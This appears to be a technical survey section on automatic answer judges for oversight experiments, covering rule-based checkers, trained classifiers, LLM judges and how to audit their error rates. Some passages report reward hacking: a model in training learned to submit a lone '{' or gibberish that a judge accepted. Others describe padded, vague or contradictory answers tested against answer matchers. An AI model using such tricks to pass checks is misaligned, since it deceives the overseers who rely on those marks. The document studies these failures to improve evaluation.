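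The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, which is a good reason to report the configuration. But by the published counts, at least 46% of those disagreements involve kinds of rewrite that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle, and few experimenters would choose that setting for LaTeX answers. Hugging Face recommends reading submitted answers with both settings together, a combination that Xin didn't test.

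Whitespace and punctuation rewrites accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. It accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop or a line break. These rewrites make up half of the test, but the configuration rejected 37% of them and only about 3% of the rest. A few lines of code that trim the ends of each answer would probably prevent many of these failures.

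These percentages do not estimate the sensitivity s in a real experiment. Xin calls the measured failure rates a lower bound on the rates for real answers, but half of the rewrites in the test concern whitespace and punctuation, and real answers may contain far fewer stray full stops. The method is more useful for checking one's own software. The experimenter can apply a few dozen rewrites to the experiment's own references, in the configuration it will use, and fix whatever fails before anyone submits an answer.

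### Why 10,001 can pass for 10,000

Xin also tested answers that were one more or one less than a whole-number reference. Three of the checkers rejected all of these answers. The cascade rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more.

The cascade accepts an answer x for a reference g when |x − g| ≤ b|g|, where b is its relative tolerance of 0.0001. An answer that is off by one therefore passes when |g| ≥ 10,000. In general, an error of size d passes when |g| ≥ d/b. For a reference of one million, the cascade would accept any answer within 100.

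The cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but that is just the share of test references that were 10,000 or more. The rate would be zero on problems with small answers and could be close to 100% on counting problems with large ones. Being off by one is also a natural mistake in a counting problem.

The Qwen2.5 checker uses the same tolerance. In the copy on Hugging Face, a programmer warns in a comment that the tolerance has a "significant impact" on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers. The code also contains a disabled alternative for whole-number references, which rounds the submitted answer before comparing. Rounding would stop 10,001 from passing but let 71.4 match 71. It is safer to require exact equality when the reference is an exact whole number, and to apply a tolerance only to measured or rounded quantities.

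### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based judges on model-written answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected two responses to each question, 8,000 in total. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference. The table gives the judges' recall (sensitivity) on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models.

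| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Verl's judge relies mainly on string matching, and on the hardest dataset it rejected 22% of correct answers. The other two judges parse LaTeX and did better. On a dataset of general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

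Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only these models solve, where the rules more often misjudge the answers. If the same holds for overseers, the script will wrongly reject a larger share of correct answers in an arm with better assistance, and the measured benefit of the assistance will be too small.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. For Math-Verify on the science questions, it was 98%. On the maths datasets, it was above 99% in nearly every case, with a low of 98.8% for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1. It is easy to read this as a false-match rate of about 1%, but f is a share of the wrong answers, and with P for precision it equals

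f = [p × s × (1 − P)] / [(1 − p) × P].

A precision of 98.8% and a sensitivity of 0.877 imply a false-match rate of about 1% if half of the answers are correct, and about 4% if 80% are correct.

These results depend on GPT-4o's labels. Two people checked 1,000 of them, including 200 from the science questions, and agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.93. They had the same instructions as GPT-4o, which were to compare the answer with the reference. Their agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o compares answers reliably, but it doesn't show that the references are right.

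*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, which covered only rejected answers. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times and marked the results with the PRIME checker. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models re-marked these, and the researchers counted as correct the 87,000 (38.5%) that both accepted. They read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

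The 38.5% figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. With about a million responses in total, the checker's sensitivity could still have been as high as 90%. The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends on how good the answers are. A checker with 90% sensitivity and no false matches would be wrong in 9% of its rejections if half of the answers were correct, and in 47% if nine in ten were. So experimenters shouldn't use 38.5%, or any similar figure, to correct their own results.

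### Letting a model re-examine the rejections

Most errors of a rule-based judge are false mismatches, so passing its rejections to a language model and leaving its acceptances alone should improve it. If the rules have sensitivity s and the model accepts a share r of the correct answers they rejected, the combined sensitivity is s + (1 − s) × r. On Skywork-OR1, the rules had a sensitivity of 0.877, and the best model Huang and colleagues tried, a small one trained for this task, accepted 84% of the correct answers the rules had rejected. The formula gives 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84, or about 0.98, and the measured sensitivity was 0.976.

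The combination can't reject anything that the rules accepted, so it keeps their false matches and can add more. Precision on Skywork-OR1 fell from 0.988 to 0.980, a drop smaller than the disagreement between GPT-4o and the human checkers. But if 80% of the answers were correct, these figures would imply that the false-match rate rose from about 4% to 8%. The combination is usually still worth using, because it reduces the share of correct answers rejected from 12% to 2%. The experimenter should also have someone check a sample of the acceptances, since re-examining only the rejections biases the result upward.

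A model in this position can also be fooled in ways that rules can't. When Huang and colleagues used one such model in reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to submit a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the re-examining model accepted as correct. Human overseers have little reason to try this, but training against the answer judge can reward an AI system for doing it, so rewards from that judge are poor evidence that the system's answers have improved.

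### When to use rules and what to fix in advance

Rules alone work well when the answers are numbers or short expressions and the experimenter controls how overseers enter them. A form that shows overseers the parsed answer and asks them to confirm it would prevent many extraction and parsing errors. Rules alone are a poor choice when answers contain ordinary words or mix several notations, as the results on science questions show. For cases in between, applying rules first and then using a model to check the answers they reject will usually do better than either method alone.

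The experimenter should fix and report these settings before seeing any results:

- The checker's version and the version of its parser. Kydlíček (2025), in *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers*, lists 17 releases of Math-Verify in under a year. He and colleagues found only trivial differences between two of them, but Xin reports that behaviour changes with the version of the parsing software underneath.
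- How the program finds the answer. Hugging Face recommends telling respondents to box it and giving boxes priority over other patterns.
- How the program reads the reference. He and colleagues put each reference in a box before parsing it, because parsing it bare sometimes changed the expression.
- The tolerance, and which questions require exact equality.
- Whether units, percentages and the order of items count. Imperial's script has a percentage option switched on by default, and the experimenter should check whether it lets 50 match 0.5.
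- The time limit, and what happens to an answer without a verdict. The simplest fair rule is to have a person mark it without knowing which arm it came from.

Settings meant for training may be too strict for measuring oversight. Hugging Face advises developers who use Math-Verify for rewards to switch off some of its repairs to malformed LaTeX, so that models learn to write valid formulas. Researchers measuring oversight have no reason to penalise an overseer for a missing bracket, so they should leave those repairs on.

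## Trained classifiers and language models as answer judges

Rule-based checkers become unreliable when answers contain ordinary words. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry question whose reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". A model replied in a full sentence, giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol, and a rule-based checker rejected it. A language model can recognise that the two answers agree. An experimenter can either train a small model solely to judge answers or give a general-purpose model written instructions for doing so.

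### How an equivalence classifier decides

An equivalence classifier learns from examples with four parts: a question, a reference answer, a submitted answer and a label. The label is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For the rope problem, where the reference is (√6/18)P, one example might contain P/(3√6) with the label 1, and another P/(6√3) with the label 0. The model reads the first three parts as a single text and produces a number z, which a standard formula turns into a score between 0 and 1:

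q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training applies a penalty of −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0, and adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. For a true match, a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a noncommittal score of 0.5.

The experimenter turns scores into verdicts by picking a threshold t, and the classifier accepts an answer when its score q ≥ t. Suppose five correct answers score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.40, and five wrong ones score 0.65, 0.30, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02.

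| Threshold | Correct answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false mismatches. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, the best threshold can be calculated from how bad each error is. Let a be the harm from a false match and b the harm from a false mismatch. For an answer with score q, the expected harm is (1 − q) × a from accepting it and q × b from rejecting it, so the classifier should accept when q is above a/(a + b). This threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and 0.75 if a false match is three times as bad.

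However, calibration can fail on new answers. If a classifier was calibrated on a set where half the answers were correct, its scores will be too low on a set where nearly all are correct. The experimenter should therefore check the threshold on answers like those in the experiment, then use the same threshold in every arm.

### What trained judges have achieved

*Tomayto, Tomahto* (2022) describes an early classifier of this kind. It used BERT, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and was trained on the paper's human ratings.

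Later trained judges often write out their reasoning. Ma and colleagues needed such a judge to train models on about 230,000 questions from physics, finance and other subjects. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini's verdicts on them. The model takes the question, the reference and the answer extracted from the response, reasons about them, and ends with "true" or "false". On 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, it agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify.

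This is a big improvement over rules, but the test included only answers that Gemini had accepted, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore estimates sensitivity, taking Gemini's verdicts as the truth, and doesn't measure false matches. Rejecting a fifth of the correct answers would also be a serious fault in an oversight experiment.

Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs that reward models during training. They report that xVerify, another trained judge from 2025, classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained model's results by only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards. The small gain matters little for an oversight experiment, which needs accurate marks rather than a better-trained model.

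The most detailed results come from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), who returned to the older kind of classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They collected responses from 36 models on 15 test sets, and a larger language model, Nemotron Super, labelled each response as correct or incorrect. Eleven people made 3,212 labels and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a 210-million-parameter model on about a million labelled examples, which took about 20 GPU hours. The trained model judges an answer in about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor.

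The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agree with Nemotron's labels. The last column shows the average of the published results for a prompted model almost 70 times larger.

| Type of question | Rules | Classifier | Classifier without the question | Rules, with classifier if no answer found | Qwen3 14B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 98.0 |
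| Answers from a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 84.5 |
| Maths | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 94.9 |

Using the classifier only when the rules can't find an answer helps little and can't replace re-examining every rejection, because most of the rules' errors come later, when they compare the answers.

The classifier's lead over Qwen3 on passages may be partly an artefact, because it was trained on Nemotron's labels and the test measures agreement with Nemotron. Reproducing any quirks in those labels therefore raises its score. Nemotron's labels also differed from human judgements in 2.5% of cases, so differences of a point or two between judges mean little.

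Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. The researchers tested two versions of BLEURT, an older model that scores how similar two texts are. Both reached about 80% on the AIME 2024 maths competition but only 15.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. A judge that rejected nearly everything would produce this pattern, since most of the AIME answers were wrong and most of the ARC-Easy answers were right. BLEURT may have needed a threshold other than 0.5. If rejecting everything scores 80% on AIME 2024, the new classifier's 89.8% is only about 10 points above that baseline.

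Its accuracy hardly changes over a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that most scores are close to 0 or 1. But accuracy can stay flat while false matches fall and false mismatches rise by the same number, so the experimenter needs to check the two rates separately.

The classifier could be more accurate for one arm than another if the arms use different AI systems. Its accuracy on maths was between 81% and 84% for responses from three Ministral models but 98.5% for responses from the small EuroLLM 1.7B. Part of this gap probably reflects how often each model was right, since a weak model's many failures may be easy to mark. Accuracy also depended on the format of the training answers. On free-form answers about passages, a classifier trained on similar answers reached 91.6%, while one trained on answers that followed a set format reached 84.3%. All of these answers came from models,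 so the results may not hold for people, who abbreviate and make typing errors.

### Writing instructions for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model needs no training examples, but the experimenter has to decide what to show it and what to ask for. Chandak and colleagues published their prompt, which is a good starting point. It contains the question, the reference, the response and an instruction to answer 0 or 1. A response matches if it has at least as much information as the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the other way around.

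Including the question in the judge's input takes little extra compute and is sometimes necessary. Leaving it out lowered the BERT-style classifier's score by five points on answers from passages, but made no difference in maths.

It is less obvious whether the judge should get the whole response. That would avoid extraction failures, but an overseer's response may repeat the AI system's arguments, and text that persuaded the overseer could also persuade the judge. Chandak and colleagues let models reason freely but gave the judge only the text between answer tags. Overseers could similarly type their final answer into a separate box, and only that answer would go to the judge.

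The same prompt instructs the model to check only for a match and not to assess whether the response is correct. Without this instruction, a model might solve the problem itself and overrule the reference. The instruction seems sensible, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test the prompt without it, so its effect is uncertain. A judge that follows it will also repeat any mistake in the reference. Experimenters who want a model to look for faulty references should make that a separate step.

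The prompt's rule for matching numbers needs changing for some questions. It accepts a number if it differs from the reference by less than 1% of their average. Under this rule, 101 matches 100, so off-by-one errors pass on any counting problem with an answer of 100 or more. The people who labelled answers for the study also used a 1% limit, so comparing the model with their labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

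Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict doesn't seem to help much. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried it with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion, and found no gain in accuracy. Accuracy also improved little with model size above about 10 billion parameters. Reasoning might still help with long unit conversions or unusual algebra, which are only a small part of those tests.

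The software then has to read the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes debate runs in which models chose between responses A and B, and the software recorded A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. It kept no record of these cases, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of a large change in the results came from debate. Recording an answer judge's unreadable verdicts as "no match" is a similar mistake. The experimenter should save the judge's raw output and count unreadable verdicts as missing.

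Yang and colleagues also tested 18 upgrades of the judge to a larger or newer model, and only two brought an improvement in accuracy that held up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of their tests involved choosing the better of two responses, which is a different task from matching. The practical lesson is still to use one version of one model for every arm, and to re-mark every answer if that version has to change.

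### Matching a reference and judging without one

A model can also mark answers without a reference. This is usually harder than matching, because the judge must know the answer or at least be able to check it.

Chandak and colleagues compared the two on three test sets. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance. If P_o is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and u and v are the shares that each marks correct, then

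π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = ((u + v)/2)² + (1 − (u + v)/2)².

The correction matters when most answers are right. If 70% are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

The first test used Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, with Math-Verify's verdicts as the ground truth.

| Method | π |
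|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer against the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the answer against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, taking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

The bottom three rows compare the answering model's multiple-choice results with its free-form answers. About half of the free-form answers were correct, so a π of 0.97 means the judge agreed with Math-Verify on roughly 98.5% of them, and 0.72 means about 86%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did better with the reference than a model with 671 billion without it. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that a reference helps most when the judge doesn't know the answer.

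The other two test sets, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, have many answers in words, so the researchers needed human labels. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B) answered questions without seeing the options. Two of the researchers independently compared the answers with the references, using web searches and calculators. They marked 800 MMLU-Pro responses, spending about a minute on each, and four responses to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, spending about five minutes per question.

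They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. They kept only the questions that both thought met these conditions. This left 493 of the 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 from GPQA-Diamond. An earlier step had removed more than half of MMLU-Pro because DeepSeek-V3 rated those questions as hard to answer without the options. Law, history and psychology lost many of their questions.

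On the remaining questions, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama matched answers to references about as consistently as the two people agreed with each other, and Qwen3 4B came close. Models judging without a reference did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made this way were wrong answers marked correct.

This is strong evidence that recent models can match answers, but because of the filtering, it applies only to the questions best suited to matching. It doesn't cover questions with several distinct answers, which an oversight experiment might well include. The annotators also assumed the references were correct, since they often lacked the expertise to check them.

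Judging without a reference can be easier when a question has many valid answers. For example, if a question asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop, a program can quickly check whether the answer has one. Comparing the answer with a stored reference network is difficult, and a mismatch would not make the answer wrong.

For most other questions, a judge without a reference is a poor choice. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhou and colleagues tested such a judge on answers from progressively stronger models, and the share of wrong answers it correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Oversight experiments are about strong AI systems and hard problems. Moreover, in verdict scoring, the overseer's task is to decide whether an answer is correct without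 a reference. A judge that does the same is a second overseer, so its verdicts can't serve as the truth unless there is separate evidence that it is much better at the task.

### Which way model judges err

Unlike rule-based judges, language models often accept wrong answers, and one set of figures shows how large the problem can be. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed methods for training models when the marks are unreliable. According to Gupta and Joshi, their two judges had these error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems:

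| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |

The language model was worse in both directions. If half of the answers were correct, about 29% of those it accepted would be wrong.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect matching that Chandak and colleagues found, also on competition maths. The studies used different judges and answers. The rules probably differed too, because if Math-Verify had missed 10% of the correct answers in Chandak and colleagues' test, even a perfect matcher would have agreed with it only about 94% of the time. Neither result describes language models in general, so an experimenter who cites the better one to justify an untested judge could still get poor matching.

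Some model judges err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones, which may make them easier to spot than natural mistakes. The yes-or-no grader in Feng and colleagues' tests also leaned towards rejection, mainly because its references were old or incomplete. The survey adds that specialised judges tend to be more accurate than general models but miss valid variants of an answer.

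Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a judge's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it uses rules or a language model. This seems right, although in nearly every study, scripts that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. An experimenter using a model judge can't assume a direction and has to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. Hard cases deserve particular attention because the survey reports that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy on them, compared with 8 for the best systems.

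### Padding, hedging and graded marks

Chandak and colleagues' prompt allows a response to contain additional possible answers, and they acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether this could be exploited. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested it. They had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in three or four sentences, and then in three other styles:

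- A longer answer of 10 to 15 sentences.
- A vague answer that offers several candidates when the model is unsure.
- A contradictory answer that puts the option the model thinks most likely near the start and the least likely near the end, and presents them as equally valid.

Four models then compared the responses with the references. The researchers report that all three styles scored lower than the plain answers, except when Gemma 2 2B was the judge on GPQA-Diamond. Their detailed results show that Qwen3 4B also scored the vague style slightly higher than the plain answers in two of its four yes-or-no comparisons on GPQA-Diamond. Many scores fell by a large amount, and none rose by much.

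Padding does affect language models in other tasks. Yang and colleagues found that adding a meaningless string to a response biased models choosing the better of two responses. The measured bias was 0.55 for the smallest model and about 0.13 for the best ones. A reference answer may protect against this by giving the judge something definite to look for.

Yes-or-no marking was more robust to the vague style than marking on a scale from 0 to 1. The style turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9.4% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, but it raised the graded score on 13% to 49% of them. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because any increase in a graded score counted, even from 0.3 to 0.4. However, when Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers, the average graded score also rose in seven of eight comparisons, though only slightly. Oversight experiments usually need a yes or no anyway, so there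 is little reason to ask for a grade.

The study had no human labels, so it can't show how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Scores may have fallen partly because the answers got worse, especially since the prompt for the vague style said that accuracy wasn't necessary. Still, the results suggest that an overseer has little to gain from padding or hedging. This is reassuring because people who are unsure will do both without meaning to cheat.

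The choice of judge model mattered more than the style of the answer. Gemma 2 2B sometimes marked every response in a group as correct, which isn't plausible for these two models on graduate-level science questions. The good results that Chandak and colleagues got from small Qwen models therefore don't extend to every small model. Gupta and Joshi note that some model judges also accept responses with no content. A program should catch these before they reach the judge.

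### Choosing a judge

| Type of judge | Typical error | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms | Numbers and short expressions that overseers enter in a form |
| BERT-style classifier | Depends on the threshold and on who wrote the answers | Large numbers of answers similar to its training examples |
| Small trained model that reasons first | Rejects valid variants | Re-examining a script's rejections, especially in science |
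| General model with a reference, yes or no | Either direction, depending on the model and prompt; repeats errors in the reference | Free-text answers to questions with one correct answer |
| General model with a reference, graded | Gives credit for partial or vague answers | Finding doubtful answers for people to check |
| General model without a reference | Accepts wrong answers, especially from strong AI systems | Tasks with many valid answers that are easy to check directly |

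## Measuring the answer judge's own error rates

Once an experimenter has chosen an answer judge, they need its sensitivity s and false-match rate f on the answers that the experiment produced. They can estimate both with an audit, in which experts mark a sample of those answers by hand. A few hundred marked answers are usually enough to expose a bad judge, but not to prove that a judge is very good.

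### Why published error rates may not transfer

A judge's error rates depend on the form of the answers, so rates that someone else found for the same judge are no substitute for an audit. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several checkers with human labels on 5,556 answers to maths problems. A checker that parses numbers was right on 99.2% of small numbers but only 75.0% of answers ending in a full stop. A small trained judge's accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 97.9% across types of answer. A different mix of answers would change the overall accuracy of either one.

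The 15 models tested in *Variation in Verification* (2025) rejected more of the correct answers on harder problems. A sensitivity published for an easier test set is therefore probably too high for an oversight experiment.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which system wrote the answers. In *QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, experts marked 925 answers from ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, accepted 16% of all the wrong answers but 29% of its own wrong answers. There were only 28 of its own, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

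Artificial test sets are also prone to what medical researchers call spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include too many clear-cut cases. Test sets built from rewritten or corrupted answers carry the same risk.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND Corporation, compared language models' scores with experts' scores on the same tasks. The models scored essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The models used a rubric and had no reference answer, so the results don't show how well they would match answers to references. The researchers measured the average distance between a model's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On 48 biology answers,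 GPT-4.1 was off by 12% and three non-experts by 19%. This 7-point gap shrank to 1.5 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders.

Dev and colleagues also tuned the instructions automatically, using practice answers that language models had written and scored. On the harmful requests, this raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 47% of the scale, but the other four models' errors changed much less. They suspect that the tuned instructions fitted the practice answers too closely, and they advise developers to validate their graders against domain experts before using them.

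### Choosing and marking the answers

An audit for an oversight experiment could follow these steps:

1. Collect the final answers from every arm, with the judge's verdict on each.
2. Within each arm, draw a random sample of accepted answers and a separate random sample of rejected ones.
3. Shuffle the samples together and remove anything that reveals the arm or the verdict.
4. Have two experts mark every answer independently.
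5. Save their original marks, then have them discuss their disagreements or ask a third expert to decide.
6. Weight each marked answer by the number of answers it represents.

The sample of answers to audit has to be random. If researchers pick answers that look suspicious, they will overestimate the judge's error rate and cannot tell by how much. A random sample is informative even when the judge is bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to correct estimates using audits. In simulations, the method's statistical guarantee held even when all the judges failed on the same 8% of items, because it relies on random audits and not on the judges' accuracy.

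Experts who know that the judge accepted an answer may be inclined to accept it too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a good precaution, in which one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. Accepted and rejected answers also need the same marking procedure. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that confirming positive results with a better method than negative ones can make a medical test look more accurate than it is.

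The experts should first decide whether the answer is correct, using the question and any sources they need, and only then look at the reference, so that a faulty reference can't mislead them. They need four possible outcomes:

- Correct.
- Wrong.
- Reference wrong, with a note on whether the answer is correct.
- Cannot be decided.

The last two are often necessary. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reviews 80 remaining disagreements between a judge and the stored labels, and attributes 53 to faulty labels or ambiguity and 27 to the judge. If experts could choose only "correct" or "wrong", they would have to force many such cases into one or the other. An answer with a wrong reference still counts towards s and f, because the experiment marked it, either incorrectly or correctly by luck, but the experimenter should report these cases separately.

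### Working out s and f

Suppose the judge accepts 700 of 1,000 answers. Experts audit 100 accepted answers and find 4 wrong. They also audit 100 rejected answers and find 20 correct. Each audited acceptance represents seven answers and each audited rejection represents three, which gives these estimates for the whole experiment:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% of 700 = 672 | 20% of 300 = 60 | 732 |
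| Wrong | 4% of 700 = 28 | 80% of 300 = 240 | 268 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity s is 672/732, or about 92%. The false-match rate f is 28/268, or about 10%. This is higher than the 4% error rate among accepted answers because there are far fewer wrong answers than accepted ones.

Answers that the experts cannot decide on can change these results considerably. If 5 of the 96 accepted answers counted here as correct were undecidable, treating them as wrong would raise f from 10% to 21%. The experimenter should calculate the results both ways and report the range.

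Suppose the experts audit only the rejected answers. They learn that the judge rejected about 60 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, but not how many of the 700 accepted answers are wrong. If that number is x, then f = x/(x + 240) and s = (700 − x)/(760 − x).

| Wrong answers among the 700 accepted | f | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92% |
| 28 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 | 29% | 91% |

All three rows fit the audit equally well. The audit gives a reasonable estimate of s if few accepted answers are wrong, but no useful estimate of f. A larger audit of rejected answers, even one as large as Xu and colleagues', wouldn't help estimate f.

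### Verification bias

A simpler calculation, using the raw counts from the 200 audited answers, gives the wrong result. The judge accepted 96 of the 116 correct answers (83%) and 4 of the 84 wrong ones (5%). These figures differ from 92% and 10% because rejected answers make up half of the audit but only 30% of the experiment.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects which patients get a definitive diagnosis, and researchers then calculate the test's accuracy from those patients alone. Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to adjust for it in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that, for each test result, their method takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to the unverified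 patients. The table of 1,000 answers uses the same method, with the judge's verdict as the test result.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of how large verification bias can be. A scan is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if cancer is as common in the rest of each group as in the patients biopsied, the scan caught about 67 cancers and missed about 50, so its sensitivity is only 57%.

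The audit of 1,000 answers has the opposite bias. It oversamples rejections, which makes the estimated sensitivity too low but doesn't affect the finding that 4% of accepted answers were wrong. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about medical tests, provided that the test result alone determines who gets checked. If other information influences which answers are checked, the 4% figure becomes unreliable too.

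Ready-made formulas can introduce the bias unnoticed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate sensitivity as the share of human-confirmed correct answers that the judge accepted. This works if the audited answers are a simple random sample. The formula would wrongly give 83% if applied without weights to the 200 answers in the example.

### How many answers to audit

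The estimates of 92% and 10% look equally solid, but the audit gives a much better estimate of s than of f. One way to see this is with Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit a sample reasonably well. If experts find k errors in n answers, the 95% Wilson interval is

[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For 20 correct answers among 100 rejections, the interval is 13% to 29%, which puts s between 89% and 94% if the other audit result is held fixed. For 4 wrong answers among 100 acceptances, the interval is 1.6% to 9.8%, which puts f between 4% and 22%. Finding one more wrong answer would raise the estimate of f from 10% to 13%.

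The next table shows how larger samples of accepted answers would help if 4% of them were wrong each time.

| Accepted answers audited | Wrong answers found | Interval for the share wrong | Resulting range for f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 3% to 28% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 4% to 22% |
| 200 | 8 | 2.0% to 7.7% | 6% to 18% |
| 400 | 16 | 2.5% to 6.4% | 7% to 16% |

These ranges would be slightly wider if they included the uncertainty about rejected answers. But the intervals are somewhat too wide for describing these particular 700 answers when the audit covers a large share of them. Even so, the experimenter should usually use any extra marks on accepted answers, because f is the less certain figure.

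Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. If a share e of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an e of about 3/n, so 100 accepted answers without an error could still come from a pool in which 3% are wrong. In the example, that would be 21 wrong answers out of 700 and a false-match rate of 8%. To show that f is below 5%, the experts would need to check about 170 accepted answers and find them all correct.

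Small counts cause the same difficulty in medicine. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate in such cases, because a change in one patient's diagnosis shouldn't alter the result so much.

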